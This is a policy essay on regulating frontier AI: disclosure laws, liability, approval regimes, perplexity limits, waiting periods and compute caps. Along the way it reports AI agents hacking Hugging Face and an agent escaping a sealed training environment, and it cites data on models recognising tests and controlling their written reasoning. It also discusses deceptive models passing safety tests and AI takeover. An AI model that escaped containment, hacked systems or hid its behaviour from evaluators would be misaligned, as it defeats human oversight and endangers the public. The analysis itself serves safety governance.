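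Incident reports work mostly indirectly, and SB 53's reporting duty has already failed to cover an important case. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if it subverts the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public found out about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The White House task force that oversees the accord has since told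 companies to report such incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The threshold excludes near misses, which are the most useful warnings of a disaster that would leave nobody to learn from it. Lowering it would add little burden, but Dickens points out that incident reporting would still depend on luck, because there may be no small accident before the large one, or nobody may notice it. Other governments and the public will also learn little from the reports, and they will learn it slowly. California's first summary is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later, and both will contain only anonymised totals.

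Employees may know about a danger before any regulator does. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees who take such warnings to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

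However, Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who these rules protect. The final text covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a danger might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, but building a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal.

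The indirect benefits depend on somebody using the information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says lawmakers may write ineffective rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report says California still needs better capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. It is uncertain whether lawmakers will tighten rules once they have the evidence.

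### Making developers pay for the risk

Liability gives a company a financial reason to find and fix dangers that no regulator has thought of. A company that releases a risky model keeps the profit, while most of the possible harm falls on strangers. If the company had to compensate everyone it harmed, it would count that harm among its own costs. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, for example, the company's expected cost would be $100 million, and it would gain by spending up to that amount on a safeguard that removed the danger.

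People harmed by AI can already sue under American tort law, which covers injuries other than breaches of contract. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* concludes that developers who take too few precautions face significant legal risk if their models cause large-scale harm. In most such cases, the victim would have to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A careful company might therefore pay nothing even if its model did great damage, whereas strict liability would make it pay however careful it had been.

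Negligence is hard to judge when the technology is new and nobody has settled what reasonable care is. Disclosure rules could help, because a court could compare a company's precautions with its own published framework and with those of its competitors. But neither state law gives victims a new right to sue. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost liability provisions in the legislature after lobbying by the technology industry.

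Liability cannot fully cover the largest harms because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof". Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At $10 million per life, that amount would compensate for 140,000 deaths. If a disaster killed a tenth of the world's population, it would cover less than 0.02% of the harm, at the same value per life.

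The limit weakens the incentive well before that point. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people carries an expected harm of $100 billion. But a company worth $1.4 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $14 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 billion in expected harm. In practice its expected payment would be even smaller, because causing the disaster would reduce the company's value. After human extinction, nobody could enforce liability at all.

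Compulsory insurance would partly help, since an insurer would want to inspect a company before covering it, but insurers have limited funds too. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an escaped AI agent does $1 million of damage, and one in every 10,000 such escapes would lead to the disaster that kills a million people. That disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the risk adds $1 billion to the expected cost of each escape. A court could add that amount to the damages, and a large developer could afford to pay it.

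The plan would make near misses expensive while the company still existed to pay for them. But someone would have to convince a court that the chance of catastrophe was one in 10,000 rather than one in a billion. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they far exceed nine times the compensation. In this example they would be 1,000 times the compensation, so American lawmakers would probably need another legal form for the charge. Liability is therefore more promising for accidents that a company could survive than for catastrophes.

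### What experts and companies expect

RAND also asked experts which kinds of law and policy could best reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of measure in January and February 2025. In a Delphi study, panel members consider the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'.

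The expert panel was not very optimistic about any of the categories. It considered the desirability and feasibility of most of them uncertain, and became more sceptical about feasibility by the end. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards, and rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. It also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

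These results are weak evidence that strict rules would fail. A measure could rate badly because the panel thought Congress would never pass it, even if it would greatly reduce the risk once in force. The panel was also small, and it answered before SB 53 became law and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel's two favourite measures resemble what the United States had by the end of 2026, and Romanosky and colleagues acknowledge that even the most promising approaches have limits.

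Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) argued that narrow rules could greatly reduce risk at a small and manageable cost. It proposed requiring companies to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way of checking that they were accurate. The law would also reward good policies, because a company could otherwise "simply declare very weak safety and security practices". The rules would be simple, since burdensome or illogical ones might turn people against regulating catastrophic risk at all.

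SB 53 includes most of the first part of that plan but little of the second. Even the full plan relies on companies strengthening their safeguards as their models become more dangerous, which they can do only if they know which safeguards will work. They have a fair idea of how to make a model refuse requests about weapons, but nobody yet knows how to be confident of controlling an AI system far more capable than its developers. Dickens's doubts about misalignment therefore apply to Anthropic's plan too.

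Light rules can still be worth having. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and that a disclosure law has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a warning that leads governments to halve the risk. The law then lowers the risk from 5% to 4.75%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction would justify spending more than 1% of American GDP for ten years, and publishing safety reports costs far less. The law would be worth its cost even if both numbers were much smaller, but almost all of the risk would remain.

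Anthropic's position has changed since 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company backed transparency first because nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed the most important ones. It supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois for that reason. Amodei now writes that such measures "are not enough" and had "felt like all that was possible". He proposes treating frontier models more like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test them for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block models that fail. He adds that governments may need to go further, perhaps relatively soon, if AI comes to threaten humanity as a whole.

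## Making AI development conditional on evidence of safety

An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before its planes can carry passengers. Under an approval regime for AI, a developer similarly could not train, use or release a frontier model until it had shown that the risk was acceptable. The biggest change from disclosure laws is that the developer would have to wait if nobody knew whether its model was dangerous. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a company go ahead in that situation once it has published the required documents.

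### From trigger to appeal

A company could be required to get approval before it starts a large training run, first uses a new model internally, or releases the model to customers. If approval is required only before release, the company can spend months using an unapproved model to help build the next one. Requiring approval before training prevents this, but the company then has to predict what the model will be able to do, because there is no model to test yet.

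Next, the company submits its safety case. Suppose it wants a new model to write code on the company's servers, and officials worry that the model might copy itself to outside computers. The company could argue that the model can't do this, and present tests in which it failed even when researchers encouraged it to try. If the model can do it, the company would have to argue that monitoring and restricted access would stop an attempt, or that the model would never make one. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it stops being true as models improve. To show that a capable model would never try, the company would need to know how the model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

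Outside reviewers then look for weaknesses. They might repeat the tests, try to defeat the safeguards or question staff. A regulator uses their findings to approve the model, refuse it or attach conditions, such as keeping it off the internet. A company refused approval can fix the problem and reapply, or appeal. Appeals offer some protection against a biased or careless regulator, but they could undo much of the benefit if the company is allowed to keep using the model during the appeal. Companies could also challenge the rules themselves. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog notes that a single US district judge can freeze a new regulation while a lawsuit is pending.

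### From company promises to law

AI companies first tried a voluntary version, called a "responsible scaling policy". In such a policy, a company names the test results that would oblige it to add stronger protections, and says it will pause if it cannot add them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the idea, made an influential case for these policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He praised Anthropic's early policy for its concrete thresholds, and thought the one for its third safety level was well over 90% likely to take effect before an irreversible catastrophe. Preliminary guidance for the fourth level included making a positive case that the model was safe, which he said would "require novel science".

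Christiano estimated that a very good policy, implemented well, could reduce the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before any catastrophe, which would give companies a chance to add protections or stop. But he did not think such policies could replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He also thought that even a tenfold reduction would leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling it "responsible" for private companies to run a 1% risk of extinction.

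One commenter called Christiano's tenfold estimate "wild". They argued that even if the tests worked almost perfectly, they would probably lead to a pause of only a few years, which might not be enough to solve the underlying technical problem. They thought that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk only from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if the problem turned out to be extremely hard, and that a huge industry halted for years would put far more effort than usual into solving it. He also clarified that his estimate assumed international coordination to regulate AI, rather than companies acting alone.

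The state laws have since made such policies compulsory for large developers, but they lack the outside oversight that Christiano wanted, because no official has to agree that a company's protections are adequate. Companies sometimes stop voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a sealed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now argues for shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

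### Amodei's principles for legislation

In his November essay, Amodei proposes making much of this law. His five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the first three, whose details Lifland quotes, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment, the company's ability to monitor it, and its security against theft. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

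Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test the model. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, judging whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described. These evaluators could make a safety case much harder to fake, because someone who can talk to engineers and look at internal systems may find what the company left out of the documents it submitted. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

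Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". This power would go further than the EU's, which covers only the European market. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. His wording still falls somewhat short of a full approval regime, in which a company would have to prove that its model was safe. If the government may block a model only because it is too risky, inconclusive evidence could leave officials with no grounds to act.

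His speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help improve its successors. For pacing more generally, he favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Mowshowitz quotes two further conditions. States should be free to go beyond the federal law in most areas, and a company that complies should still be liable for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. Without the second condition, companies could use official approval as a defence against lawsuits.

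### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before moving past each limit. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

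To measure capability, OpenAI suggests "perplexity", which indicates how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and mathematics, and its developers' software rewards good results. Perplexity covers only the first stage. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

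loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. With a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain value until they met the safety condition.

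OpenAI's chief scientist set out the reasoning a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the other methods developers use merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He published OpenAI's measurements, although they give competitors a clearer view of its progress. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as algorithms improve, because it applies to how well the model predicts, however little compute the training used.

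But a model can become much more capable without predicting text any better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining. He adds that scores depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens, so regulators could not easily compare different companies' models.

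Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. He first objects that loss leaves out progress from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports his evidence in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

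Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model. Even honest companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time gained by a limit to find better ways to train models.

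Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds that among open-weight models (which anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability has risen 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would be, particularly since companies facing a limit would look harder for other ways to improve their models.

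Kaplan would therefore also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These come closer to what makes a model dangerous, but they are harder to measure than perplexity. Constantin notes that OpenAI's plan also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh on a proposal meant as a starting point, but a company could currently endorse it without changing what it does.

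### Weighing evidence from models that recognise tests

All these plans depend on evidence that is getting less reliable. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from companies' reports on their own models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of test runs, up from 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and compared with 0.76% in real internal sessions. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 33.8% of samples contained explicit signs that the model was aware of being tested.

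Counting these remarks may understate how often models notice they are being tested. Iyer also cites results on Anthropic's models in which spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11% to 2.3%, while the share of tests the models identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. An assessor who counted only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the models were noticing fewer tests.

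Good test results are much less informative if a model might recognise the tests and behave differently because of it, though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily do so. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals that it would hide. Suppose also that a safe model always passes their tests, and that a deceptive one has a 50% chance of recognising them and behaving well throughout. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls only to 11%. To get that chance down to 1%, officials would need tests that a deceptive model passed no more than about 4% of the time. Running the same tests again would not help much if the model could recognise them each time.

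Reading a model's written reasoning can give assessors better evidence than its behaviour alone, but this may not last either. In tests that Iyer cites, GPT-6 Astra could control what appeared in its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, could do mathematics that takes a person about 31 minutes. If OpenAI's first limit is to depend on whether people can monitor models, developers may need to decide fairly soon where to set it.

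Measuring what models can do is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, report this problem for the skills involved in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Without good measurements, a regulator may not notice that a model has passed the threshold at which a company should have asked for approval.

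Westover doubts that companies could produce convincing safety cases at present, even with honest models and skilled regulators. Westover writes that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Christiano saw much the same gap in 2023. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval", because safety cases would rest on confusing and controversial judgements and the pressure to continue would be strong. A regulator could instead refuse every such model, in which case the approval regime would amount to a halt.

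Regulators could also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A published standard would normally prevent some of this favouritism, but Westover thinks safety cases are too complicated and unsettled for anyone to write a good standard yet. Lifland accepts that contested decisions are unavoidable but still wants the government to have Amodei's blocking power. He sees "many huge problems" with it but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the benefits and dangers of their own work.

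### When compliance replaces safety work

Approval regimes can also direct safety researchers towards the wrong dangers. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with an invented company whose new model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising some faces. The regulator will not approve it until the company fixes this. Alice, who works on the safety team, is far more worried about abilities that nobody has fully explored. She has spent two months looking into them and a colleague has spent one, but neither has found anything. Her manager tells her to work only on getting approval or lose her job. Everyone involved knows the rules are out of date, because Congress passed them before the technique that worries Alice existed.

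The essay predicts that real cases of this would be very common and only somewhat less obvious. It argues that lawmakers are unlikely to pick the right theory of AI safety in advance, because there are almost as many theories as theorists. It also warns that regulators tend to favour organisations they know well. In another of its stories, a small group cannot get permission for a harmless experiment on how models work, while large companies and defence contractors get approval for huge training runs.

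Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, responds to worries about badly designed regulation by arguing that its most common effect would be to slow AI unintentionally. She also thinks the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from failing to stop it when it is dangerous. A mistaken rule may therefore still do some good if it delays a dangerous model.

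That reply works only if the rule slows the dangerous work. In Alice's case, the regulator delays the release, but nothing in the story stops the company's other researchers from using the model to build a stronger one. The rule takes time away from safety research and may not slow capability research at all. If the company also needed approval to use the model internally, the same foolish requirement would at least delay both. Amodei's principles could reduce the danger further, since embedded evaluators could pursue worries like Alice's that were not on the official checklist. But they would need the freedom to do so, and a regulator short of skilled staff might assign them to the checklist too.

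### Whether to slow down before finding danger

Westover's other main objection would apply even if risk assessment were perfect. He imagines a regulator with a magic box that shows whether using a particular model would cause direct harm. Blocking only the models that failed would still leave important dangers. A thief could steal the recipe for a powerful model from a company that had never used or even built it, then build the model without seeking approval. A rule tied to individual models would let companies keep making discoveries they couldn't protect.

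He also thinks the approach makes cooperation harder. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous, but they can see that a company that slows down now is putting itself at a disadvantage. A sudden pause after a model failed its assessment might leave too little time to negotiate with other countries. Companies might also avoid releasing models or giving them revealing tests, since bad behaviour could halt development. The public would then know less about what the most advanced models could do.

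Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more favourable to limits based on risk. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, say he prefers blocking internal use of models, mostly as part of a regime based on risk assessments, to making companies move compute away from capability research. Such a block stops a company from internally using the model that worries assessors, and internal use is where OpenAI's agents went wrong in the summer of 2026. It can also be relaxed once the company fixes the problem. A cap on research compute, by contrast, slows every company it covers, including one that has made its models safe.

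This advantage depends on whether assessors can tell which companies have done so. If they wrongly approve a dangerous model, a limit based on their assessment gives no protection, whereas a research compute cap would still slow the company down. Westover agrees that risk assessments should inform how fast AI develops, and wants governments to help build a proper science of them. But he thinks there is already enough evidence, including the Hugging Face break-in, that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. He would restrict AI research now, without waiting for assessors to judge each model.

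## How much time rules that slow AI research would buy

Rules that restrict AI research directly would delay dangerous AI models. Estimates of the delay range from a few days to about a year, depending on the rule. Almost all of these estimates come from one computer model, built by the AI Futures Project.

### What goes into AI progress

A company needs training compute, experiments and labour to make a better model. Training compute goes into the long runs that produce finished models. Experiments test ideas for better algorithms, data or training methods on a smaller scale, and they also need chips. The labour comes from human researchers and, increasingly, from AI agents. The agents' contribution depends on how good they are and how many the company has the chips to run.

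Forecasters often combine these inputs into "effective compute":

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company trains with three times as many FLOP, and its new methods get twice as much out of each one, effective compute rises sixfold. Experiments and labour raise software efficiency, so a company can make progress without adding training compute.

A limit on training compute alone lets companies keep searching for better methods, while a limit on experiments slows that search. Limiting experiments matters more as AI takes over coding, because companies can then write code for far more experiments than they have chips to run. Moving human researchers to other work slows progress today but would do little once AI did all the research. Restrictions on AI agents matter little while people make most of the research decisions, but they matter a great deal once AI makes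 most of them.

Researchers disagree about how closely AI progress follows the supply of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out a simple theory in which better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so all progress depends on compute. It measures progress by the "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. In this theory, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But the theory assumes that AI cannot set off runaway improvement through software alone, and the possibility that it can is one of the main reasons people want to slow AI research.

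### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project does allow for runaway improvement. Its model, set out in *AI Futures Model* (2025), follows a leading company through a series of milestones, including these:

- An automated coder can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's AI research, which makes its human researchers obsolete.
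- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could do nearly all white-collar work.
- A superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

In the simulations, AI at first speeds up research mainly by writing code, which lets the company run experiments sooner. Once AI does all the coding, the pace depends more on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this too, it does all the research. Progress then keeps accelerating only if research taste improves fast enough to make up for good ideas getting harder to find. Otherwise, the acceleration dies down and further progress requires more chips.

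The group originally estimated when the first milestone would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Staff probably overestimate the speedup, but this distorts the trend only if the overestimate grows over time.

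In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo assumes that the part of the speedup above 1 doubles every five months and that full automation corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. Going from 4 times to 20 times would then take about 13 months. If full automation instead corresponds to 32 times, the full model's median, it would take about 17 months.

The forecasts cover a wide range. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for full automation of coding was mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085. With his settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year and a 43% chance within three.

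METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to do all AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's expected date had moved more than four years earlier in eleven months.

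A revision that large is reason for caution about the delay estimates too. Only some of the model's settings rest on data, and its builders describe the rest as intuitive guesses. The delay estimates also depend heavily on how fast progress is after the first milestone, and Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that he trusted the model less on that speed than on when the milestone would arrive.

### The estimated delays

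| Restriction | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
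| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures for the training run and the waiting periods are medians, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Larsen and Dean give the figure for the cap and call it a rough estimate.

The figures for the longer waiting period are generous because Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in small steps might avoid part of the wait. But Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially.

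Gould and Bostock (2026), who are outside the group, ran the same model as far as superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These results fit Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because a mistake in the model would affect both. Gould and Bostock point out that the delay from a 60-day wait, about a third of a year, is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

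### Why a postponed training run buys so little

The six-week postponement in the table is Anthropic's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He says no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

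That is compatible with Lifland's two to three days, because Amodei is thinking about how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals, and Lifland about how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's other research continued, so its researchers could keep finding better methods for the postponed run. If software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, the estimate Chan and colleagues use, six weeks of improvements would make the run about 24% more efficient. The company could also keep improving its existing models and using them for research.

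Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A commenter on the announcement says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety work, which would separately slow the company down.

If a government delayed training runs but didn't restrict other research, better methods would accumulate unused. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang". The overhang could make the delay short and dangerous, because capabilities might jump once training resumed, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. An approval regime that applied only to training runs would have the same problem.

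### Why caps act sooner than waiting periods

A research compute cap reduces the chips available for training, experiments and AI agents all at once, so it slows research from the day it takes effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, where 64% of a company's compute goes to capability research, a 15% cap would cut capability research compute by more than three quarters.

A waiting period makes a company do its research with older models but doesn't restrict its chips. If the wait lasts T days, the speed of research today depends on what models could do T days ago. At today's pace this slows research only a little, because a 60-day-old model is only slightly worse than a new one. If progress became ten times as fast, a 60-day-old model would be as far behind as a 600-day-old model is today. A 14-day wait delays full automation of AI research by an estimated two weeks, and delays the point when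 AI can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Lifland and Dean would ideally use both, because the cap has an immediate effect and the wait has a later one. They rate caps as equally good as waits or slightly better, but think the two are close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible. They also consider a freeze, which would bar any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research, regardless of the model's age.

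A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute allows more research as the company buys more chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures Project's model and assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would regain its original amount of research compute in about 17 months. It would still have far less than it would have without the cap, but research would be speeding up again. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a cap on the total amount of research compute, which would not loosen in this way. A tax that rose with research compute would apply below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder.

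The effect of a waiting period depends on when it starts and what the company may do during it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests starting with 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended. The company could continue training in the meantime, because blocking training would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused methods accumulate. The wait might have to get longer as models improve, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. In an emergency, the auditor could release a version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

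### Doubts about the model and the size of the proposals

The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on how quickly AI acquires good research judgement. ronbodkin divides this into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up at full scale, which AI can practise because it can check the answer. The other is knowing whether those results measure anything of real value, which is much harder to check. ronbodkin assumes that AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast as in the AI Futures Project's model. This change alone delays the arrival of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is a longer delay than any restriction in the table produces.

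The slower forecast makes a claim such as "about a year" hard to rely on, though it does not show that restrictions are useless. The simulations may be more useful for comparing restrictions. There are straightforward reasons to think that a strict cap would delay AI more than postponing a single training run would, even if both estimates are badly wrong.

Häggström objects that the proposals are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if research stood still during each 14-day wait, the delay would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days, which allows for research continuing with older models, is less than half that.

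Häggström had compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the only safe option is to stop the car. He also objects that Amodei supports longer waits but won't adopt them unless competitors do the same.

Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a "first small step". Lifland is less critical of it than Häggström. He calls the delay "non-negligible" and the practice useful, but he too wants waits longer than 90 days. Larsen and Dean's own proposal is much stricter, but they think the year it gained would most likely be too little to prevent AI takeover. They would want governments to spend that year setting up something more durable.

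### Checking where the compute goes

A cap means little unless somebody can check how a company uses its chips. Waiting periods need much the same checks, because a company could otherwise use a restricted model on chips that the auditors couldn't see. Larsen and Dean therefore propose verified compute disclosure, in which companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and outsiders check the figures. For the company in their example, the figures before and after a slowdown would be:

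| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To produce these figures, the company first logs every job on its chips. Larsen and Dean would have it record, for each experiment, who started the job, the type of chip, the time used, the code and data, and any AI agents involved. For customer use, it would record the account, the model and the amount of text, but not the conversation if the company has promised not to keep it.

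Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses both AI and people to classify each job. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This definition is deliberately broad because a company could otherwise relabel much of its research as safety work. But a cap would then also restrict some useful safety research. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that many cases are borderline.

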